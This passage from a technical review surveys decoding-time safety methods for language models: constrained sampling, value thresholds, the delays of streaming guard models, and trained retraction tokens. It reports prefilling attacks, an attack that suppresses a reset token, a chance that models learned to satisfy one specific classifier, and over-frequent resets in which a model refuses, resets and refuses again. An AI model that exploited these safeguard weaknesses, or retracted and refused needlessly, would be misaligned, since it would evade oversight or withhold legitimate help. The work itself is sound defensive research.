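| Masking | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| ASAp, restarting after each failure | 1.72 | 321 |

ASAp scored badly because it often reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after only a few tokens. A common vowel appears in so many possible responses that recording them one by one made little progress. When errors were rarer, ASAp and AprAD performed about equally well. In a programming test, a checker looked for invented function names. On the tasks where the methods produced different code, a 15-billion-parameter model passed 25.9% with AprAD, 26.1% with ASAp and 22.1% with masking. AprAD made 8% more model calls than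 unconstrained generation, and ASAp made 56% more.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) applies a similar test to code, but runs it after every new token. As soon as the checker finds that most of the likely continuations are invalid, AdapTrack reconsiders the earlier tokens, even if the current text has not failed. In the example, AdapTrack therefore tests every response that opens with A, and the share is the correct 8.3%.

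AdapTrack's main example is a request for a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice is `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in the current version of the library. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, does exist. Masking allows the first token, "matrix", because other valid names begin with it, and blocks "rank" two tokens later. The most likely result is then `matrix_power`, a different operation to which the model originally gave a probability of 0.2%. After AdapTrack subtracts the invalid name, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack then keeps the token with a probability of 0.91%, and otherwise goes back and picks another.

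Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions whose names had changed between versions of a library. With the new version, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right name 7.2% of the time without constraints, 18.4% with masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code, AdapTrack raised accuracy from 35.6% with masking to 49.3%. The gains were smaller on general programming problems, where the same model solved 64.2% of one benchmark with masking and 69.2% with AdapTrack. On the renamed functions, AdapTrack needed about 60% more model calls than masking.

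Limiting each rollback to between two and eight tokens, depending on the test, preserved most of the benefit. But function names are short, so eight tokens can be enough to reach the beginning of the name. The result therefore gives little reason to expect short rollbacks to work when a response agrees to a harmful request 150 tokens before the checker reports a violation.

### Resampling from chosen positions

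Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the distortion without recording any failures. They first generate a complete valid response by masking, then revise it repeatedly. At each step, the system picks a position, erases everything after it and generates a new ending by masking. It then either accepts the new response $y'$ or keeps the old one, $y$. The probability of accepting is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

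where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current response is $y$. The formula penalises responses that masking proposes too often. Each response depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain, and its distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows.

Suppose the system restarts from the beginning at each step of the A and B example. It always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts a move from B to A only 1% of the time. The share of responses that open with A falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and eventually to 8%. If the system only rewrote the text after the opening, it could never leave A, so the proof requires some chance of restarting from the beginning.

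The researchers compared three rules for picking the position: choosing uniformly at random, favouring places where the model was uncertain, and always restarting. Compared with masking, these reduced the measured divergence from the target after ten steps by average factors of 2.1, 2.4 and 5.1, respectively. Restarting worked best even though it reuses nothing from the current response. In a separate test, they used the generated files to look for bugs in database software. The three rules differed little there, but favouring uncertain positions did best, with files that exercised 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking.

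### The paraphrase problem

Most of these experiments used rules that a program can check exactly, and many failures shared a prefix. But a safety violation in ordinary language can be worded in many ways. If a harmful passage has 20 places where either of two wordings would work, it has about a million versions, and recording one doesn't prevent the model from generating the others.

In a modified example, A has 100 equally likely continuations, 99 of which express the same violation in different words. The checker detects each violation only at its end. Recording one failed prefix now removes 0.9% of the model's output instead of 89.1%. After the first failure, AprAD keeps the opening A 99.9% of the time and tries another wording. The table gives the calculated share of final responses that open with A.

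| Method | All violations begin with X | 99 separate wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 90% | 90% |
| AprAD | 9% | 75% |
| AdapTrack | 8% | 75% |
| Tree of failures, restarting each time | 8% | 8% |

When the violations have separate wordings, AprAD and AdapTrack usually stay with A until they find its one safe continuation. Restarting still gives the right distribution, but even with the tree it needs 8.6 attempts on average, compared with 9.2 for rejection sampling, which records nothing. When all the violations begin with X, restarting with the tree needs only 1.9.

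Parys and colleagues identify the same weakness in CARS, which performs poorly when invalid responses are spread over many unlikely branches with no common prefix. In one test, every valid file had to contain a particular line that the model almost never wrote, and fewer than 0.1% of the 2,000 attempts with CARS succeeded.

The CARS tree can also take up a lot of memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, each node takes about 751 KB because it stores two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A 500-token response that soon diverged from all earlier ones would add roughly 375 MB. On a molecule-writing task, many attempts shared prefixes, so the average tree grew only from 198 to 513 nodes when the number of attempts rose from 100 to 1,000. But on one planning task the tree reached 285 GB. The system can stop adding nodes at any time and the samples stay exact, but it then stops learning.

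The tree also applies to only one prompt, because a different prompt changes all the probabilities. CARS makes up for its overhead by drawing many samples from the same prompt, but a chat system usually needs only one safe response before it receives a new message.

Finally, the subtraction is correct only if every extension of a recorded prefix also fails. Melcer and colleagues warn that even a list of profane words requires care, because some of them occur inside harmless words. A longer response might quote an insult to explain why it is hurtful. If the checker reported the quotation, the system would also remove the explanation.

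Exact methods suit safety rules about actions with a fixed format, such as tool calls, the structured commands an agent sends to other software. A tool call leaves much less room for paraphrase than a paragraph does. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks each tool call as the model writes it. If the call breaks a rule, the system goes back to the last part that conformed, such as a completed argument.

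### What a broader record would need

To cover paraphrases, a record has to describe a situation instead of exact words, as the theorem prover's records do. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for formal grammars. A parser, the program that checks text against a grammar, keeps a state that summarizes where the text stands, and many different prefixes lead to the same state. The paper's method, SHIM, generates 1,000 responses for each grammar and records the parser's state and the next token at every step, along with whether the response turned out valid. A small statistical model learns from these records to predict the chance of a valid ending. During generation, SHIM multiplies each unmasked token's probability by that prediction.

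On 14 grammars, the simplest version that used all this information came closer to the target than masking on 12 and closer than ASAp on all 14, although the researchers limited ASAp to 100 samples. It took 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 16.6 for ASAp. A version that used only the next token was less reliable. On a database query with several nearly identical column names, it diverged from the target by 1.99, compared with 0.03 for the version that also used the parser's state and 0.08 for masking. The next token alone described prefixes too coarsely, so this version gave the same prediction to prefixes that were likely to end differently.

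No parser can determine whether a response has agreed to write fake reviews. A classifier would have to recognise that decision in any wording. It would also have to do so at the opening of the response, before there is a violation for the checker to detect, because a later record would come too late to change the decision.

Recording a description instead of an exact prefix would also change the arithmetic. For an exact prefix, the model supplies the probability to subtract. It doesn't supply the total probability of all the wordings that fit a description, and some of those wordings may end safely. The system would therefore have to estimate the chance of a safe ending from past attempts. A standard cautious estimate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$ for $s$ safe endings in $n$ attempts. Suppose the model has opened with A eight times, and all eight responses failed in different words. The estimate for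 A is then 0.1. If B still counts as safe, the share of attempts that open with A falls to $0.09/0.19$, or 47%. Recording the eight exact strings would leave it at 89%. The estimate also never reaches zero, so false alarms make an opening less likely without banning it.

Training can correct the model even more broadly. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to work well under masking. On two of its tasks, a single response from the trained model scored higher than sampling methods that generated ten times as much text. Such training could suit violations that recur across many prompts, but a system recovering from a new failure within the same response still needs a record it can update immediately.

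## Measurements of when a response becomes unsafe

A rollback system would ideally resume just before the decisive step. Nobody can compute the exact values that would locate this step, so researchers have looked for it in the effects of safety training, the scores of guard models and the internal state of the generating model.

### The opening of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families with their base models. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat models nearly always refused, using a few stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

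The researchers then forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal. Without a forced opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even base models, then, usually continue a refusal once the response begins with one.

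Conversely, when the researchers gave the chat models the first few tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's over the course of a harmful answer, and found that the probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on.

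Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and suggest that training encourages it. People rarely write example responses that start harmful and then refuse. A model that has learned to refuse immediately also seldom writes a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

In such a model, the decisive step of a request-level violation probably occurs in the opening of the response, where the model is also most likely to refuse on a second attempt. If the system rolls back only to token 50 of a harmful answer, the model resumes at a point where its safety training has little effect.

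Visible harm usually appears after the opening words of a response. *Kelp* (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each of a set of responses, and only 1.25% had it in the first ten positions. The step that makes a response unsafe could still come early, as in the fake restaurant reviews.

A response can still become unsafe after a safe opening. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a safety-trained model's predictions into only the first part of a response. This improved safety by 51 to 77 percentage points on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but by only 2 to 6 points on a set of disguised attacks, where the harm can come after that first part.

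Different training can also make safety less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, staged training suppressed tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, on average. Rolling back to the middle of a response might work better in a model trained this way.

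### A threshold on the value

These results are averages over many responses. To find the decisive step in a single response, a system has to follow its value from token to token. Einbinder and colleagues do this in value-filtered decoding, which sets a threshold $c$ and blocks any token that would take the value below it. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities:

$$p_c(v \mid x, y) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(x, yv) \ge c\}}{Z},$$

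where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method never erases more than the token it is considering, but a rollback system could use the same threshold as an alarm.

If the values are exact, the filter never makes a safe ending less likely, and every prefix it produces has a value of at least $c$. But the value of a response can dip and then recover, so the filter also interferes with some responses that would have ended safely anyway. For a single prompt, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

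$$P(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe ending}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-V(x)}{V(x)}.$$

The proof relies on the value being a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. Any change predictable from the prefix would already be included in the prefix's value.

Suppose 90% of the responses to a prompt end safely and the threshold is 0.1. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. When a response's value first falls below 0.1, its chance of ending safely is, by the definition of value, less than one in ten. The responses that ever fall below the threshold therefore include less than one safe response for every nine unsafe ones. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, at most about 11 safe ones, or 1.2% of the 900, ever fall below it.

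The paper also derives this figure from the ratio of the prefix's probability among unsafe responses to its probability among safe ones. With these numbers, a value below 0.1 corresponds to a ratio above 81. The ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale among safe responses, so Ville's inequality implies that it reaches 81 in at most one of every 81 safe responses.

The limit is much weaker for a riskier prompt or a higher threshold:

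| Threshold | Limit if 90% of responses end safely | Limit if 50% end safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 100% |

The theorem limits false alarms but does not limit how late a correct alarm can come. An unsafe response's value ends at zero, so it eventually falls below the threshold, but that might not happen until the last word.

### When the value is only an estimate

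In practice, Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value with a small neural network that takes the model's internal state as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 responses to each. The network's estimates need not form a martingale, so the theorem no longer applies.

The system sets its threshold by calibration, which guarantees a limit on the rate of false interventions. It takes a set of responses labelled safe and records the lowest score each one reaches. It then picks the highest threshold that keeps the number of these scores below it within an allowed count. For a 5% limit and 860 safe responses, that count is 42. The limit then holds on average for new safe responses, provided they come from the same distribution. It holds even with a poor estimator, but a poor estimator requires a lower threshold and so catches fewer unsafe responses.

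The experiments show how much interference the safety gains required. The table gives the share of responses that a judge model labelled harmless on two sets of prompts. The filtered results have standard errors of 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

| Limit on false interventions | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
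| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

When false interventions were limited to 5% of safe responses, the filter made no measurable difference. The actual rate of false interventions closely followed the limit, and most of the improvement came at settings where the filter altered close to half of the safe responses or more. That may be acceptable when an intervention replaces one token, and the filtered text stayed closer to the original model's than text from three competing methods did. A rollback erases much more, so false alarms at this rate would be hard to justify.

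Random errors in the scores had a limited effect on safety. Einbinder and colleagues added noise whose standard deviation was twice that of the scores within a response. The share of harmless responses fell from 92.5% to 89.5% on BeaverTails and from 93.5% to 87.5% on a third set of prompts, and did not fall on HH-RLHF. An error changes the filter's decision only if it moves a score across the threshold.

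The scores were about as informative early in a response as late in it. Given one safe and one unsafe response from HH-RLHF, the scores from the first quarter of the text ranked them correctly 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the last quarter. One possible explanation is that unsafe responses usually become unsafe early. Another is that the network detects dangerous requests rather than a change within the response, since the two responses could be answers to different prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt would separate these explanations.

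### How late guard models raise an alarm

Streaming guard models can also locate the problem, because they give a position as well as a verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that in nearly 86% of cases, the first token its streaming model flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Detection was harder when the text included the model's reasoning, where the guard found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

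Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe responses. They counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of responses and late for 2.5%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 89.9% and late for 2.2%. Each missed the rest.

However, the marked sentence was the first sentence in 91% of these responses, so the test contains few cases where harm develops late. An alarm at the first word would also have counted as on time.

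*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured the delay, in tokens, on the same responses. It compared its own detector, ToRA, with two others, after setting each to a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Median delay at 5% false alarms | Median delay at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |

The last detector's delay may come partly from requiring two unsafe-looking tokens in a row. At the 5% setting, the detectors caught 72% to 85% of the unsafe responses.

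A buffer of 40 tokens, like the one in CARE, would cover the typical delay. But the delay is measured from the start of the unsafe text, which may be well after the decisive step. ToRA's median peak score was 0.002 before the unsafe text and 0.984 after it began, so the score gave almost no warning.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) found alarms that came too early. Human annotators marked the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream and another guard, SCM, tended to stop the response before that token. The paper attributes this to overreacting to keywords. The two studies used different responses and defined the start of the harm differently, which may explain why one found late alarms and the other early ones.

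An early alarm can also be a correct forecast, which StreamGuard is trained to make. Completing the prefix several times from the point of the alarm can distinguish a forecast from a reaction to a keyword, which a comparison with the first unsafe word can't do. If the alarm were a reaction to a keyword, most of the completions would be safe.

Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which introduced SCM, describes a rule that stops the response only after $k$ tokens look harmful. A higher $k$ produces fewer false alarms but more misses. SEAT, a method from 2026, also accumulates risk over the sequence. Waiting delays detection, but a system that stops at the third suspicious token can still roll back to before the first and resume from there.

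### Signals inside the model

The model's internal state may also contain information about whether the response is going well. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a model edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told after each attempt whether it succeeded. In a paragraph written just after the model had worked out the rule, they compared the model's average internal state before and after the text satisfied the rule. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state, which they call the value axis.

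On 455 competition maths problems, the reading along this axis dropped sharply just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually" and changed its approach. Pushing the internal state towards the low end made the model backtrack more often, and pushing it towards the high end made it backtrack less, so the signal influences backtracking as well as predicting it. In code, readings were usually higher for correct solutions than for corrupted ones, although ordinary bugs were harder to detect than shuffled lines.

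The signal appears to measure the model's confidence, which can change for irrelevant reasons. After Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, that word had the highest reading among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When they told some of these models to use the preferred word in their code, the models also explained the code less. A model that is smoothly fulfilling a harmful request might be confident throughout, so a drop in the signal may not mark a safety violation.

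The signal that Zhang and colleagues studied in *Any-Depth Alignment* concerns harm, but it appears mainly at the marker they insert and is much weaker in the ordinary tokens of the response. A system could insert the marker at several positions in a failed response and check where the signal changes. However, the signal becomes clearer as the harmful text gets longer, so the change might appear only after the decisive step.

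### From values to a rollback point

Suppose a system has an estimated value $V_t$ for each possible rollback point in a response of $T$ tokens. If it resumes after token $t$, each attempt writes $T - t$ tokens. As in rejection sampling, it needs $1/V_t$ attempts on average, so the expected number of regenerated tokens is

$$\frac{T - t}{V_t}.$$

The table applies this rule to an invented 600-token response. The third column assumes a perfect check at the end of each attempt. The last column assumes that the check misses 4.9% of unsafe responses, StreamGuard's miss rate, but never flags a safe one.

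| Resume after token | Value | Expected regenerated tokens | Accepted responses that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 750 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 588 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.90 | 444 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.35 | 857 | 8.3% |
| 400 | 0.30 | 667 | 10.3% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 30.6% |

The best rollback point is token 200, just before the value falls. A system that searched backwards from the end and stopped as soon as the cost rose would choose token 400 instead, so the system has to compare all the candidate rollback points.

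Low-value points have another disadvantage when the checker is imperfect. From token 500, the model writes nine unsafe endings for every safe one, so the checker has many chances to miss one. A very late rollback point with an equally low value requires less regeneration but carries the same risk. For example, resuming ten tokens before the end at a value of 0.1 would require generating only 100 tokens on average, but the accepted responses would be just as likely to be unsafe as those from token 500.

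The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, start from the same point and run to the end. If a streaming checker stopped every failed attempt after 100 tokens, the expected number of generated tokens would fall to 411 when restarting from token 200 and to 433 when restarting from token 400. Early detection therefore makes shorter rollbacks compare better with longer ones.

The choice of where to backtrack is also sensitive to errors in the estimated probability of a safe ending. In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, these estimates differed from the observed frequency by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the prompts and the position in the response. If the true probabilities at tokens 200 and 400 were 0.75 and 0.45, reaching a safe ending would take an expected 533 tokens from token 200 and 444 from token 400, so token 400 would be the better choice.

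Sampling could give more accurate values, but 16 completions from each of the six points would take 33,600 tokens, far more than the rollback could save. A practical system therefore needs a trained estimator. The estimator should be trained on completions from the model that will do the rewriting, because the value of a prefix depends on which model continues it. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of responses when Kavumba and colleagues trained it on completions from Llama 3 8B alone, and for 85.9% when they trained it on completions from Qwen2.5 7B alone.

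### Testing what caused a fall

A fall in value shows where the risk rose, but not what would have prevented the rise. Einbinder and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to open all the fire hydrants in town. Both responses warn that tampering with hydrants is illegal in most places "without". The unfiltered response continues with "permission" and then gives a step-by-step guide, while the filtered response continues with "authorization" and advises against trying. The judge labelled the unfiltered response unsafe and the filtered one safe.

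The example includes only one continuation of each word, so chance could explain the difference, and it doesn't show that "permission" caused the violation. In three of the paper's six examples, the filtered response was unsafe when the original was safe. Testing the word would require completing both versions many times and comparing how often they ended safely. Sixteen completions of each are usually enough to tell a 0.35 probability of ending safely from a 0.90 probability, but reliably telling 0.85 from 0.90 takes nearly 700 of each.

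A violation can also depend on two choices that are far apart. Suppose a rule forbids false accusations against real people, and a story names its main character after a real politician and later has the character take a bribe. Most stories about the politician would have been harmless, so the value stays high after the name and falls at the bribe. The bribe is the latest member of the conflict set, so backjumping would return there. But the same plot would have been acceptable with an invented name. The system would have to go back to the name, change it and complete the story several times to discover this.

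## Safety experiments with models trained to retract text

Completing a response several times to find the choice that led to a violation takes more computation than most chat systems can spare. An alternative is to add a retraction command to the model's vocabulary and train the model to use it. The model's output then determines when to go back, so the system needs no separate checker during generation. Researchers have tested commands that retract the whole response, a single passage, or a number of tokens specified by the model.

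### Discarding the whole response

Zhang and colleagues introduced a reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. When the model writes this token, the software discards the response so far, and the user receives only what follows. The training assumes at most one reset per response.

The safety data consisted of 1,367 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response, and the researchers mixed in 12,260 pairs of ordinary helpful responses. They cut each unsafe response at random places until a guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified the remaining opening as unsafe. Call this opening $u$ and the safe response $y^+$. The first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, minimises

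$$-\log p(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(y^+ \mid x).$$

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening and then answer safely. The second trains it to answer safely from the beginning. Neither term rewards the model for writing $u$.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In some pairs, both responses begin with $u$. The preferred one then resets and answers safely, while the other continues with harmful text $w$. DPO compares how far training has changed the probability of each response from that of a fixed reference model. The shared opening cancels out, which leaves

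$$\log \frac{p(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u)} - \log \frac{p(w \mid x, u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x, u)}.$$

These pairs therefore train only the choice between resetting and continuing. Other pairs discourage bad resets by ranking a safe response above one that begins safely, resets and then turns harmful.

The researchers tested both stages on 1,033 harmful prompts, using greedy decoding.

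| Training | Llama-3-8B: resets | Llama-3-8B: unsafe | Gemma-2-2B: resets | Gemma-2-2B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without resets | – | 5.3% | – | 10.6% |
| Supervised, with resets | 0.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Supervised and DPO, without resets | – | 5.2% | – | 10.8% |
| Supervised and DPO, with resets | 49.9% | 1.5% | 60.6% | 6.1% |

The paper's abstract gives 6.1% as Llama's baseline, but the results give it as Gemma's final figure. Supervised training made little difference because the models hardly ever used the token. Llama Guard 2 was used both to filter the training data and to score the results, so the models may have learned to satisfy that particular classifier. On a test of general helpfulness, scored out of 10, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

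Many of the resets were probably unnecessary, since Llama reset on half the prompts, while the version without resets gave unsafe responses to only 5.2%. In one example, the model refused to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and refused again. The training pairs help explain this because they penalise a reset from safe text only when a harmful response follows, so the model never learns that resetting from one refusal to another is wasteful.

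On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final response, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. Making it much less likely doubled the rate of unsafe responses. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

Random sampling made the advantage of resets larger. A single sampled response from Llama was unsafe 14.4% of the time without resets and 2.8% with them. The researchers also sampled two responses from the version without resets and kept the safer one, which amounts to restarting once with no memory of the failure. If every prompt had the same risk, both responses would be unsafe only $0.144^2$, or 2.1%, of the time. The measured rate was above 2.8%, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain prompts, where a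 plain retry was likely to fail again.

Resets also helped against deliberate attacks. When an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful response, Llama produced a harmful continuation 85.0% of the time without resets and 2.6% with them. An attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21.0% of the time against the version with resets, compared with 73.0% against the version without them.

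Llama reset in 84.5% of responses to another type of automatically generated attack prompt, yet 37.0% of its final responses were unsafe. Even if every response without a reset was unsafe, at least 21.5% of all responses were unsafe despite a reset. A reset is the longest possible rollback, but it leaves the prompt in place, and here the prompt was part of the cause.

### Replacing one passage

In *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model retracts only the offending passage and keeps the rest of the response. It writes a backtrack token, copies the passage word for word to identify the text to remove, and then writes a replace token followed by a safe substitute.

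Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so an operator can make retractions rarer for one policy without affecting the others. This is useful when, for example, a medical researcher needs answers that a health policy would normally block.

Gemma 2 27B generated 128,000 questions and answers for training. The answers began normally and then included one or more harmful sentences, each with a safe replacement. The objective doesn't reward the model for writing the original violation, but it does train the model to copy that harmful text after a backtrack token.

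The researchers tested the method on 100 partly written responses that began helpfully and then started a toxic passage. Gemini 2.0, used as a judge, labelled 52% of the continuations from an ordinary Gemma 2 9B as harmful, compared with 9% of those from the BSAFE version. On 300 harmful requests with the opening of the response already supplied, the rate fell from 61.0% to 5.7%. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks hardly changed.

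The paper also reports 45% for a resetting model on the 100 partly written responses, and attributes this to the difficulty of resetting deep within a response. That result is weak evidence about how far back to go. Starting again on a question that is not obviously harmful would usually produce a safe answer, so most of the failures probably came from the model not resetting at all. The model was also trained with the recipe of Qi and colleagues, which teaches a model to turn from harmful text to a refusal, rather than with the preference training that made resets common in Llama.

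BSAFE's training data had a drawback that did not show up in the mathematics tests. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues trained a model on data generated in the same way, a judge preferred its answers to the standard model's only 28.2% of the time. The invented answers in the training data were generic and came from a different model than the one being trained.

### Going back by a chosen number of tokens

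Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback, or RLBF, replaces the copied passage with a number. The model writes a token for the category of violation, then a command to go back by $X$ tokens, and continues with the safe text. The researchers built 300,000 training examples, called BSAFE+, as follows:

1. A capable model, ideally the one to be trained, writes a good, safe answer.
2. A language model inserts a harmful passage at a random point where it fits the surrounding text.
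3. The target output is the category token, the command with the correct $X$, and the rest of the original answer.

The formula in the paper leaves the inserted passage out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, since the model has to see the passage to learn to retract it. Training on this data barely changed the quality of ordinary answers, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.4% of the time.

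Inserted violations may differ from the ones the model would write itself, so a second stage uses reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. A critic, which is another language model, finds the violations, and the response receives one of these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes no violation and retracts nothing | +1.0 |
| Writes a violation and retracts nothing | −1.0 |
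| Retracts text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Retracts a violation and continues safely, coherently and usefully | +1.0 |
| Retracts a violation, but the continuation is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

The training algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It also keeps some weight on the supervised examples.

These rewards determine how certain the model should be before it retracts anything. Suppose the latest passage is a violation with probability $q$, the rest of the response is safe, and an attempted repair succeeds with probability $s$. Retracting then earns $q(1.2s - 0.2) - 0.5(1-q)$ on average, and leaving the passage earns $1 - 2q$. Retracting is better when

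$$q > \frac{1.5}{2.3 + 1.2s}.$$

The threshold is 43% if repairs always succeed and rises only to 65% if they always fail, because even a failed repair is better than an uncorrected violation.

The two main tests used five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the response had harmful text inserted into the middle. The other used harmful requests from a collection of chat prompts. The table gives the range of harmful response rates across the five models.

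| Version | Harmful text inserted in the response | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| BSAFE+ (supervised training only) | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training was enough to handle the inserted text, which closely resembled the training examples. On harmful requests, where the model had to deal with its own violations, supervised training left a violation rate of at least 14%, which reinforcement learning nearly eliminated. RLBF scored about the same as the standard models on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but those benchmarks would reveal few needless retractions because their questions rarely come close to violating a safety rule.

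Retraction accounts for most of the improvement. The full RLBF model gave harmful responses to 1% of the requests. The rate rose to 7% when the researchers blocked the retraction command in the middle of responses, and to 18% when they blocked it everywhere. The standard model's rate was 24%, so reinforcement learning had made the model only somewhat less likely to write violations in the first place. The rewards do little to discourage these initial violations, since a response with a repaired violation receives the same reward as one that never contained a violation.

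The researchers also repeated the training with a weaker critic, which was right 82.0% of the time on a validation set. The harmful response rate on the requests rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%, and results on the inserted text were similar with both critics. The critic influences the model only through training, where many examples can average out its scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. The test measured only harmful responses, so the weaker critic may have caused more needless retractions that the test did not detect.

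### Where the model learns to return

In the BSAFE+ examples, the length of the inserted passage largely determines $X$, so the correct return point is always where the insertion interrupted a safe answer. The prefix up to that point should have a high value, since a safe answer originally followed it. None of the examples had gone wrong before the insertion. A model can therefore predict $X$ perfectly by recognising where a violation begins, without learning anything about what led to it.

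This is enough for most span violations, such as the insult in the sourdough answer, as long as $X$ also covers the words that lead into the violation. The training data may not be consistent about including those words. The instructions for generating insertions allow a short harmless lead-in before the marked start of the real harm. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about a vaccine continues with "There also are" before a marked passage that raises unfounded doubts about safety. If $X$ counted only the marked passage, "There also are" would remain, and the model would have to complete the sentence safely.

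Backtracking to just before the violation also works when the violation comes early, because the start of the response is then only a few tokens away. This may explain much of RLBF's success on harmful requests. In the ablation, retractions outside the middle of the response reduced the harmful response rate from 18% to 7%, and retractions in the middle reduced it by another 6 percentage points. The paper doesn't define the middle, but many of the retractions outside it were presumably near the start, where safety-trained models are most likely to refuse.

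The fake restaurant reviews are harder because $X$ has to be large enough to reach the opening. If the model retracted only the third review and then refused to continue, the response would contradict itself.

Reinforcement learning could teach the model to go back that far. No reward depends on the length of a retraction, and a longer one that leads to a good response earns 1.2 more than a shorter one that fails. But the model has to try a larger $X$ before it can receive that reward, and the supervised examples keep pulling it towards the length of the visible violation. The critic also focuses on the text after the command when it checks a repaired response, so it might overlook fake reviews that remain before the command.

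The paper's efficiency figures give a rough idea of how far back the models went. The researchers rewrote each correction in BSAFE's format, in which the model must copy the passage it retracts. This added an average of 74.8 tokens for models with supervised training and 79.1 for RLBF models. If the copied passage accounts for nearly all the difference, the average retraction was between 75 and 80 tokens, and reinforcement learning barely changed it. A retraction of that length covers several sentences but would not reach an agreement made 150 tokens earlier. The average can hide some much longer retractions, so a direct test would vary the distance between the agreement and the first visible harm and measure whether $X$ grows with it.

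### Failed text that remains in the context

The reset method and RLBF both leave the failed text in the model's context, so the value of the visible prefix doesn't determine the chance of success. A model might avoid a second insult after "People who skip this step are" because its context still contains the first insult and a token labelling it as toxic.

Failed text usually makes a model's subsequent output worse unless the model has had suitable training, as Gumaan found with tool calls. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They made each model continue from the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 72% to 35% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 95% to 77% for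 a smaller model from another family.

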